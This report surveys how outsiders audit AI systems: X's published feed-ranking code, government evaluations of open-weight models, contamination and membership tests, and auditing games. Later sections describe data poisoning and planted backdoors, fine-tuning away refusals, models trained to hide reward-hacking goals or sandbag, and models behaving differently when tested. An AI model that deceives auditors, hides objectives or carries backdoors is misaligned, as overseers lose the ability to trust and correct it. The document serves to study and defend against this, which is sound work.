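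Most of the download, which both sources put at about three gigabytes, is probably lookup tables holding the embeddings. Two standard transformer layers of that width contain roughly 1.6 million learned parameters, or about 6 megabytes. The part of the model that processes a user's history is therefore tiny, and there is little reason to expect its predictions to match those of the production model.

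Published code can still be used to check how the system is built. For example, X says that Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. An auditor could test this by running the demonstration model on the same post in different batches and checking whether the score changes. This property comes from the code and not from training, so the result should hold for a larger model that runs the same code.

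X also gave some outside researchers early access before the August release. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's claim that they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer independently. This is decent evidence that the published code is complete enough to work, but weak evidence about the feed, because a newly trained Phoenix has its own weights. Like the two spam filters with identical code and different training messages, it could behave differently from X's own copy and rank the same posts in a different order.

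### What readers found in the August code

Onyx Digital Intelligence reports that the August code has 370,523 lines, almost as many as OpenSSL, the library in which the Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for two years. But people read the August code within days, several with the help of AI. Most of the published findings rest on one person's reading, and the readers don't always agree. X's May notes list 15 predicted actions, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty, and a later reader counts 31 scores. The later reader also says the feed drops posts after 48 hours, whereas *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found different age limits for different sources and warns against quoting a single cutoff. The readers do agree on the main scoring weights, so the figures in the worked example are probably right for August.

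In the Onyx analysis, Clayton Bax traced how the system handles coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads a thread and flags replies that look like spam, then ordinary code decides whether to accept the flags. The code discards the whole result if the model did not flag the newest reply or flagged only one post. It also lets a reply through if the person who started the thread has already answered that account. A flagged reply that none of these checks clears gets a ranking score of zero and a label that limits its visibility.

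Some replies never reach the language model. Bax found that the code skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so this system does nothing about spam under a small account's posts. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments, officials and international bodies. X confirmed in its May notes that Grox handles spam detection, but did not mention these exemptions there or, according to Bax, in its August announcement. A later reader reports that reply-spam labels skip big accounts, which is consistent with part of what Bax found.

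*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections. The filter removes certain posts from recommendations and treats authors the user follows differently. A comment above it in the code quotes the relevant Brazilian law. Here too, reading the code was enough to establish that the rule exists and why X says it is there. An auditor would need records from the running system to find out how many posts the filter removed or whether it affected one party more than another.

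Published code can also show that a company has described its product misleadingly. X claims in its notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that people write by hand. But readers found a follower threshold, a discount for strangers, a penalty for frequent posters and a bonus for posts by people who follow each other. The claim may fairly describe how the model judges relevance, but readers could tell without the model weights that it is misleading about the feed as a whole.

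Bax could not find the instructions that tell the language model what coordinated spam looks like. The code loads them from a folder that X did not publish. According to a comment in the code, X withheld them to make the system harder to game. Auditors can therefore see who is exempt and what happens after a detection, but not what the model treats as spam. Bax also could not tell which language model runs in production. He found a reference to Google's Gemma family, but that doesn't prove X uses Gemma for this task.

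ETV Bharat reports Keith Coleman, X's head of product, as saying that anyone can now run the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts. He told TechCrunch, more narrowly, that people could see the filtering systems and could run "some of those systems, like the ranker and the score". The narrower claim is the believable one, because the instructions are missing and the Grok classifiers are withheld.

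### How far August answered the critics

Engadget asked three researchers about the January release. One of them, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it a "redacted" version of X's algorithm. He thought it gave people a false sense that they could use it for auditing or oversight, when this was "not really possible at all". He also said that more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks, where even X's engineers may not understand them.

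One complaint was that X had withdrawn the scoring weights it published in 2023. The August release included scoring weights again. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz complained that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but no model to run it with. The demonstration model partly addresses this, as does the fact that outsiders have trained Phoenix themselves. A model trained by outsiders might be good enough for Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test alternative feeds, but it isn't good enough for someone investigating X.

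According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. Lazzaroni therefore seems to have been mistaken in also telling Engadget that the 2023 version used actual numbers of likes and replies, and that predictions came in with Grok. The later version uses a different kind of model to make the predictions, but outsiders did not have the trained model for either version.

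Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted to see the training data, which X has not released, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever its code looks like. Suppose an auditor is testing the claim that the feed does not favour either party's politicians. Finding a rule in the code that names a party would refute the claim, but finding no such rule would not confirm it, because Phoenix could have learned to favour one side from the habits of the people whose data it was trained on.

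Thickstun's conclusion was reasonable in January but is too sweeping now, because Bax discovered the spam exemptions from the published code, and that is oversight work. But Thickstun is still right about the question most users care about: why they see the posts they see.

### Is the published code the code that runs?

All these findings describe the code in the repository. Bax says that he has not checked whether this code matches what X runs, and that nobody outside X can check without the production weights. Musk had promised on 15 July 2026 to open X's entire codebase once X had finished a review for security flaws. He also said he would invite third parties to verify that the running system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

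The August release fell short of the first promise because X withheld the Grok classifiers and the spam instructions. On the second promise, X said only that outside specialists had reviewed the code and had trained and run the scorer. That work doesn't involve inspecting X's servers. A reviewer would have to confirm which code and model weights were loaded on the machines that answer users, and keep checking because X changes both.

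The Under the Hood page offers a small, indirect check. Bax's reading implies that a reply from a grey-badge account should never get the coordinated-spam label. If a government ministry downloads its record and finds that label on a recent reply, either the running system differs from the published code or another part of it applies the same label. Many such records without the label would make the published code more credible. The check is limited because X itself produces the records and because, Kumari reports, the page began as a pilot for randomly chosen accounts that were at least a year old and had posted ten times in the past month.

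X has kept changing the feed. In October 2026 Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that X did not disclose how much influence the new models have relative to existing signals. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* adds that the announcement doesn't establish whether all users have them yet. A new model can alter every probability in the formula while the formula stays the same, so someone comparing versions of the scoring code might see no difference.

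X has also kept publishing updates. The most recent account is from December 2026, by Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, who reads each release with the help of Claude. He gives these values for the "not interested" weight:

| August | Late September | Mid-October | Early November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −43.2 | −47.52 | −52.272 | −53.07 | −55.72 |

The first two increases are exactly 10% each, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a recalculation from fresh data. Mick concludes that "not interested" now lowers a post's score more, which is true in absolute terms. Relative to likes, the penalty has shrunk slightly, from 86 likes in August to about 79 in December, because the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. If the model's probabilities also shifted over those months, the real effect of "not interested" could have grown or shrunk.

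Mick also found a change that he could not confirm was live. X now labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its description, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of these posts. For post B in the worked example, with the lower report estimate, this would cut the score from 0.097 to just below zero. But the final switch that applies the rule is missing from the public code. Mick guesses that it is on, because X would be unlikely to look up the labels of 200 posts for every feed and then ignore them. This is a sensible guess, but an auditor couldn't report it as a finding.

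### Studying the feed without its code

Researchers can also treat the feed as a black box and measure its output or its effects on people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, for seven weeks. Random assignment matters because people who choose the algorithmic feed may already differ in their politics from those who avoid it.

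Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with X, and their opinions became more conservative on several topics, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party identification in either group. They also examined the posts and found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news outlets.

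People started following conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed and kept following them after it was turned off, which plausibly explains the difference between the two directions. Reading the code could not have revealed this, because the effect depends on how users respond to the feed. Even a complete copy of the model would not have shown how their opinions would change.

Unlike code reading, the experiment shows that the algorithm as a whole had an effect, but it doesn't isolate the part responsible. It also tested the 2023 feed, which X has since replaced. Repeating it on the current feed would take months, and X could change the model several times before the results came out.

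*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the feed with what users say they value, and attributes the mismatch to people reacting to things they would not choose to see more of. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), people who called themselves Democrats got more posts designed to provoke anger, for reasons that remain unclear.

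The published formula suggests how this could happen. X's list of predicted actions has a single entry for replies, so a furious reply and a friendly one count the same toward a post's score. Someone reading the code could equally guess that the feed would reward provocation or that the heavy penalties for muting and reporting would prevent it. The study provides evidence that the penalties did not prevent it for many users. It can't explain the difference between Democrats and others, and neither can the scoring weights, which are the same whatever a user's politics. The difference might come from the model's predictions, the accounts people follow or what was being posted at the time. To separate these possible causes, a researcher would have to rerun the same users' requests through the production model, changing one thing at a time, which only X can do.

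## What can be learned from published weights when the training data is withheld?

Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, which X withholds. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights, run the model on any input and see what it does. The developers usually keep the training data private, along with most of the evidence about why the model behaves as it does.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

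The simplest advantage of downloaded weights is that they don't change. A company can update a closed model without telling anyone, so a researcher who repeats an old test may be testing a different model. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) uses only open-weight models for this reason, each with a documented version that others can download and retest. If two auditors get different results from the same weights, the difference must come from how they ran or scored the test, or from chance.

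Auditors can also record a model's activations while it runs. This is useful because advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that behaves well only during tests might show a different internal pattern when it recognises a test, which someone who sees only its answers would miss.

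A third option is to train the model further to bring out abilities that prompting alone does not reveal. Researchers often use weights in these ways. In the papers sampled for CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, researchers using closed models did almost nothing except prompt them, while most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights.

### How a government institute tests an open-weight model

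The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) describes a check in five steps:

1. It ran the weights on cloud-based processors, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends.
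2. It repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the result. This made a serious error in the set-up unlikely.
3. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields. It had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.
4. It controlled the token budgets and the software through which the models used tools, to keep the comparison fair.
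5. It combined the results into a single ability score for each model.

Two of the nine benchmarks use questions that are not public. The table shows both of them, with three public ones for comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
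| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |

For the fifth step CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that

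probability that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older. The single score does not show that V4 nearly matches the best models in mathematics but trails them badly on abstract puzzles.

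The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steady gap between Chinese and American models where CAISI shows a widening one. Because the weights are public, a sceptic can rerun the public benchmarks, but outsiders need CAISI's help to rerun PortBench, whose questions are private. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but it also requires readers to trust CAISI.

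CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) follows much the same design. Z.ai had claimed that its new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on that test than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI still thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

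The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached the same conclusion about cyber ability using 70 of its own tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But in a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI gives that result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios. It adds that its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune the models for the tasks.

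The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average.

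The same page gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's earlier report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither explains the difference. If both teams ran the same weights, it presumably comes from the set-up or from chance. Set-up can affect scores considerably; CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An auditor who wants others to reproduce a score therefore has to publish the settings as well as the model's version.

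### Testing what the model could be made to do

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. The nonprofit SaferAI also got no refusals on its offensive-cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

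These results set only a lower limit on what someone could get from the model, as CAISI acknowledges. It tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact, but people who download a model can train them away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of public text models fine-tuned for that purpose. Even if the version Z.ai released refuses malicious requests, a modified copy shared a week later may not. An auditor has to alter a copy and test it to learn what the weights make possible.

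*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. This estimate of worst-case risk depends on how hard the testers tried, and they worked for the developer.

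OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR (2025), OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One urgent recommendation was to run more checks on a test of laboratory protocols. The risk rating depended heavily on this test because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the model had not beaten the baseline.

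Few other developers publish anything comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls gpt-oss the only frontier open-weight model known to have come with such tests. Inkling is another. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company adversarially fine-tuned variants of the model because it could not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. It also had three outside organisations test for other dangers.

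*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that most evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook risks that come with open weights. It proposes four practices, which RAND's summary identifies only as PE1 to PE4. It also makes the broadest count of what developers did, covering 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four of the proposed practices, and most met none.

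In a separate framework for testing open-weight models, Tse and colleagues ask developers to simulate tampering, compare the model with tools people can already get, give auditors full access to the weights and internal states, and test again after any material change. Z.ai co-wrote the framework but, according to CAISI, published no cyber or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

Once the weights are public, outsiders can run the missing tests themselves, but fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tests run after publication also come too late to stop the release. Government review may not fill this gap. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the voluntary American review programme apparently excludes open-weight models.

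### Did the model learn the answers?

Without the training data, an auditor can't easily tell whether a model worked out an answer or memorised it. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its questions were in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a 500-question benchmark without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 100. It will get those 100 right and about 240 of the other 400, for a score of about 68%. That is higher than the score of a model that has memorised none of the answers and can solve 65%.

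CAISI's private questions are one defence against contamination. V4 scores 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini drops by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder for models of this strength. V4's gap to Opus 4.6 is better evidence, because it grows from 5 points on the public test to 16 on the private one. The wider gap is consistent with contamination, but also with V4 being better at repairing software than at rewriting it.

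An auditor can sometimes prove from the model itself that it was trained on a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on the order of the questions in a benchmark file, which is usually arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than other orders. In the simplest version, the auditor computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. The method worked on a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and a benchmark of 1,000 questions. But it wouldn't detect training on shuffled or reworded questions, so a negative result doesn't show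 that a model is uncontaminated.

### Was a particular text in the training data?

A novelist or a patient may want to know whether a developer trained a model on one specific text. Membership tests look for evidence of this by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well, but models also predict unseen text well if it is ordinary enough.

Researchers often grade tests of whether a text was in the training data by AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which involves training many comparison models, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. For many individual texts, randomness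 in training affected the verdict so much that it was no better than a coin flip.

A test with an AUC of 0.7 can produce mostly false positives when few of the texts checked were in the training data. If the scores of training texts and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 10% of unseen texts will catch only about 29% of training texts. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 articles, of which 50 were in the training data. The test will flag about 15 of those 50 and about 95 of the other 950, so roughly six of every seven flagged articles will be false positives. An outside auditor would probably do worse, because the comparison models need training data similar to the developer's, which is withheld.

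*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that combines weak signals from many texts to test whether a whole collection was in the training data. In the paper's trials, the method identified the collections that a model had trained on, with no false positives. It requires a second set of texts that closely resemble those in the collection and that the model certainly never saw. An author might have unpublished drafts that qualify, but most people have nothing suitable.

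Published weights can also be used to test whether a model can reproduce a text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely models were to continue passages word for word. They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that the largest models did not memorise most books. A long exact match is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since models don't memorise most of their training data.

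### Sources, consent and the origin of a bias

Even proof that a book was in the training data leaves most legal questions open. The weights do not show whether anyone consented to its use, and they could look much the same whether the developer bought a licence, downloaded a pirated copy or collected quotations from thousands of web pages.

An auditor with the weights can establish that a model rates identical job applications lower when the applicant has a certain kind of name, and may be able to find the activations involved. The cause of this bias could be old web pages, the people who graded the model's answers, or synthetic examples written by another model. The developer needs to know which, because each requires a different repair. Researchers could trace a change in behaviour to individual training examples using Olmo's published preference data, but nobody can do that for GLM-5.2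 unless Z.ai shares its data.

Some developers filter dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but their claims about this filtering are difficult to check. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked well in several studies but that one version was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also report that comparisons are hard because model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed.

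Fine-tuning offers some indirect evidence of whether a developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched after training. An auditor could therefore retrain a copy of the model on dangerous material and measure how quickly it gains the knowledge. If a handful of examples is enough, the original model had probably already learned the material. If the retraining works slowly, the filtering claim becomes more believable, though the auditor still can't tell which documents the developer removed.

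### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is especially hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, an auditor who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of activating the backdoor.

An attacker may need little influence over the training data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of planted documents. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which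 would have made larger training sets harder to poison.

The behaviour planted in the main experiments was harmless, as the models only produced nonsense. More complex behaviour might take more documents to plant, and the result may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Still, developers collect text from websites that anyone can edit, so a developer could unknowingly release a backdoored model. Without the training data, an auditor can't search for planted documents and has to look for their effects in the weights.

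Attackers can also change a model after its release. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a controlled experiment by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Checking the original developer's signature would expose such a change, but not a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed the model.

Scanners can find some backdoors without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by a Microsoft team, describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the planted examples. It extracts memorised text from the model, then checks whether any fragment causes abnormal changes in the model's output and internal attention patterns. This check requires access to the weights.

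The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The researchers also knew what type of backdoor they were looking for. An attacker who has read the paper could try to avoid leaving memorised traces, and a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour in varied ways gives the scanner less to recognise.

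Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) examine whether a perfect scanner is possible at all in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and backdoors that let their maker change the verdict on any input by altering it slightly. They prove two main results, both about auditors with realistic computing power:

- Assume that secure digital signatures exist, as most online security does. Then any classifier has a backdoored version that an auditor with black-box access can't tell from the original. Even with access to both, the auditor could not find a single input on which they differ.
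- Assume that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard for any efficient algorithm. Then, for a certain family of simple models, an auditor who has all the weights and all the training data can do no better than guess whether a model has a backdoor.

The second result is more surprising for auditors because it means a developer could publish all its training data and still hide a backdoor. But the proof covers models in which training adjusts only the last layer, on top of a layer of random numbers. It does not extend to large language models, because developers train those by adjusting every layer. The result is also not evidence that anyone has put such a backdoor in a released model, or that ordinary poisoning is undetectable, since the Microsoft scanner detected most of its test cases.

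If the assumptions hold, though, no efficient scanner can certify every kind of model as free of backdoors. An auditor who scans GLM-5.2 and finds nothing can report which kinds of backdoor the scanner detects and how often it missed them in trials, but not that the model has no backdoors.

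## How much do training data and model internals add to an audit?

Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets its weights but not its training data, and someone who pays to use a closed model gets neither. Researchers disagree about how much an audit loses when these parts are missing. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one team hides something in a model and others look for it with different tools. Evidence also comes from a real case in Rotterdam, where journalists obtained the code, trained model and training data of a system used to look for welfare fraud.

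### What the dispute is about

In their 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access will miss too much, for several reasons:

- A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Failures that only unusual inputs cause, such as backdoors, slip through.
- The auditor sees only the combined result of all the system's parts, and may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.
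- A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without repairing the underlying flaw.
- Asking a model to explain its answer is little help, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. A program can use these to work step by step towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of trying inputs blindly.

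Casper and colleagues also give an example about flattery, in which the claim being audited is "The model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics." An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples and look for a pattern. An auditor who can see the activations can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This would be stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations, but auditors may rarely get this result, because a capable model whose input includes "I'm a conservative" is likely to represent that somewhere in its activations.

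Training data and development records help auditors find the causes of a system's problems. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. If auditors learn that everyone who rated a model's answers came from one group, they know which biases to test for.

Cen and Alur instead ask what an auditor could prove from each part of a system alone. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices. So can the same training procedure, or the same architecture without its weights. In about 2017, for example, Facebook's feed began to give emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read the procedure in 2017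 could have asked why the company chose that number, but could not have measured its effect.

Only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system that people use, so Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least black-box access to it. Black-box access exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test after the developer changes the architecture.

These positions are mostly compatible. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always enough, because it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues do not want to abolish black-box tests, which an auditor with the weights can still run. Neither team would accept an audit of the training data alone as proof of how a model behaves.

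They differ most on whether test results can be trusted. Cen and Alur say that human recruiters can pretend to be fair while an auditor watches, but that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice. That is true only if the developer gives the auditor the same system as everyone else and has not tuned it to the test, and if the model doesn't act differently when it detects a test. The case for looking inside the system is therefore strongest where someone may be hiding how it behaves.

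### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025. They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective, which is to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its trainers wanted, and trained it to conceal that objective.

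*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface did not. The result favours Casper and colleagues, but it comes from a single model and only one team was limited to queries, so differences in skill or luck could also have played a part. It also can't show how much the weights and the data each contributed, because it compares a team that had both with a team that had neither.

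Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game, because they learn the answer the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. For each version, they trained one model not to confess with a weaker method and another with a stronger one.

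The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows the results when it also had one other tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
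| Many answers that the tool begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, and each relies on a second AI model to write varied prompts. The five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with ordinary chat.

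One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was a trace of its training data. The agent so compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

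These results weaken the case for internals less than the table suggests. The best tools require control over the exact format of the text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat page doesn't give users. The agent also used its tools badly. It was easily distracted by misleading output, and it never tried a basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. A human specialist might learn more from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted each behaviour through brief, narrow extra training, and such behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that develop over the whole of training. The agent never had the training data, so *AuditBench* doesn't show how much that data would help.

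The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Auditors also struggled in a game with models that hide their abilities during tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the auditing team correctly classified one of five models when it could not train them and two of five when it could. The extra access helped a little, but the team would have done about as well by guessing.

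### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, ask whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. The "data" in their paper's title means queries to a finished model and its answers, not training data.

The researchers used a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task, in place of a human auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many adjustable numbers (parameters) it contained, using the parameter count as a stand-in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

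| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations for each model |
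| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

For all three tasks, access started with only the model's output, then added its numerical confidence, and then the activations of one layer after another, from the output back towards the input.

**Fairness gaps.** The probe estimated the demographic parity gap, which for a model f and two groups A and B is

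gap = | average of f(x) over group A − average of f(x) over group B |

The probe's error is the difference between its estimate and the true gap. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is statistically expected, since the gap depends only on outputs. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who tests 50 of each would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Activations can't replace those extra applicants, although they might help explain the gap.

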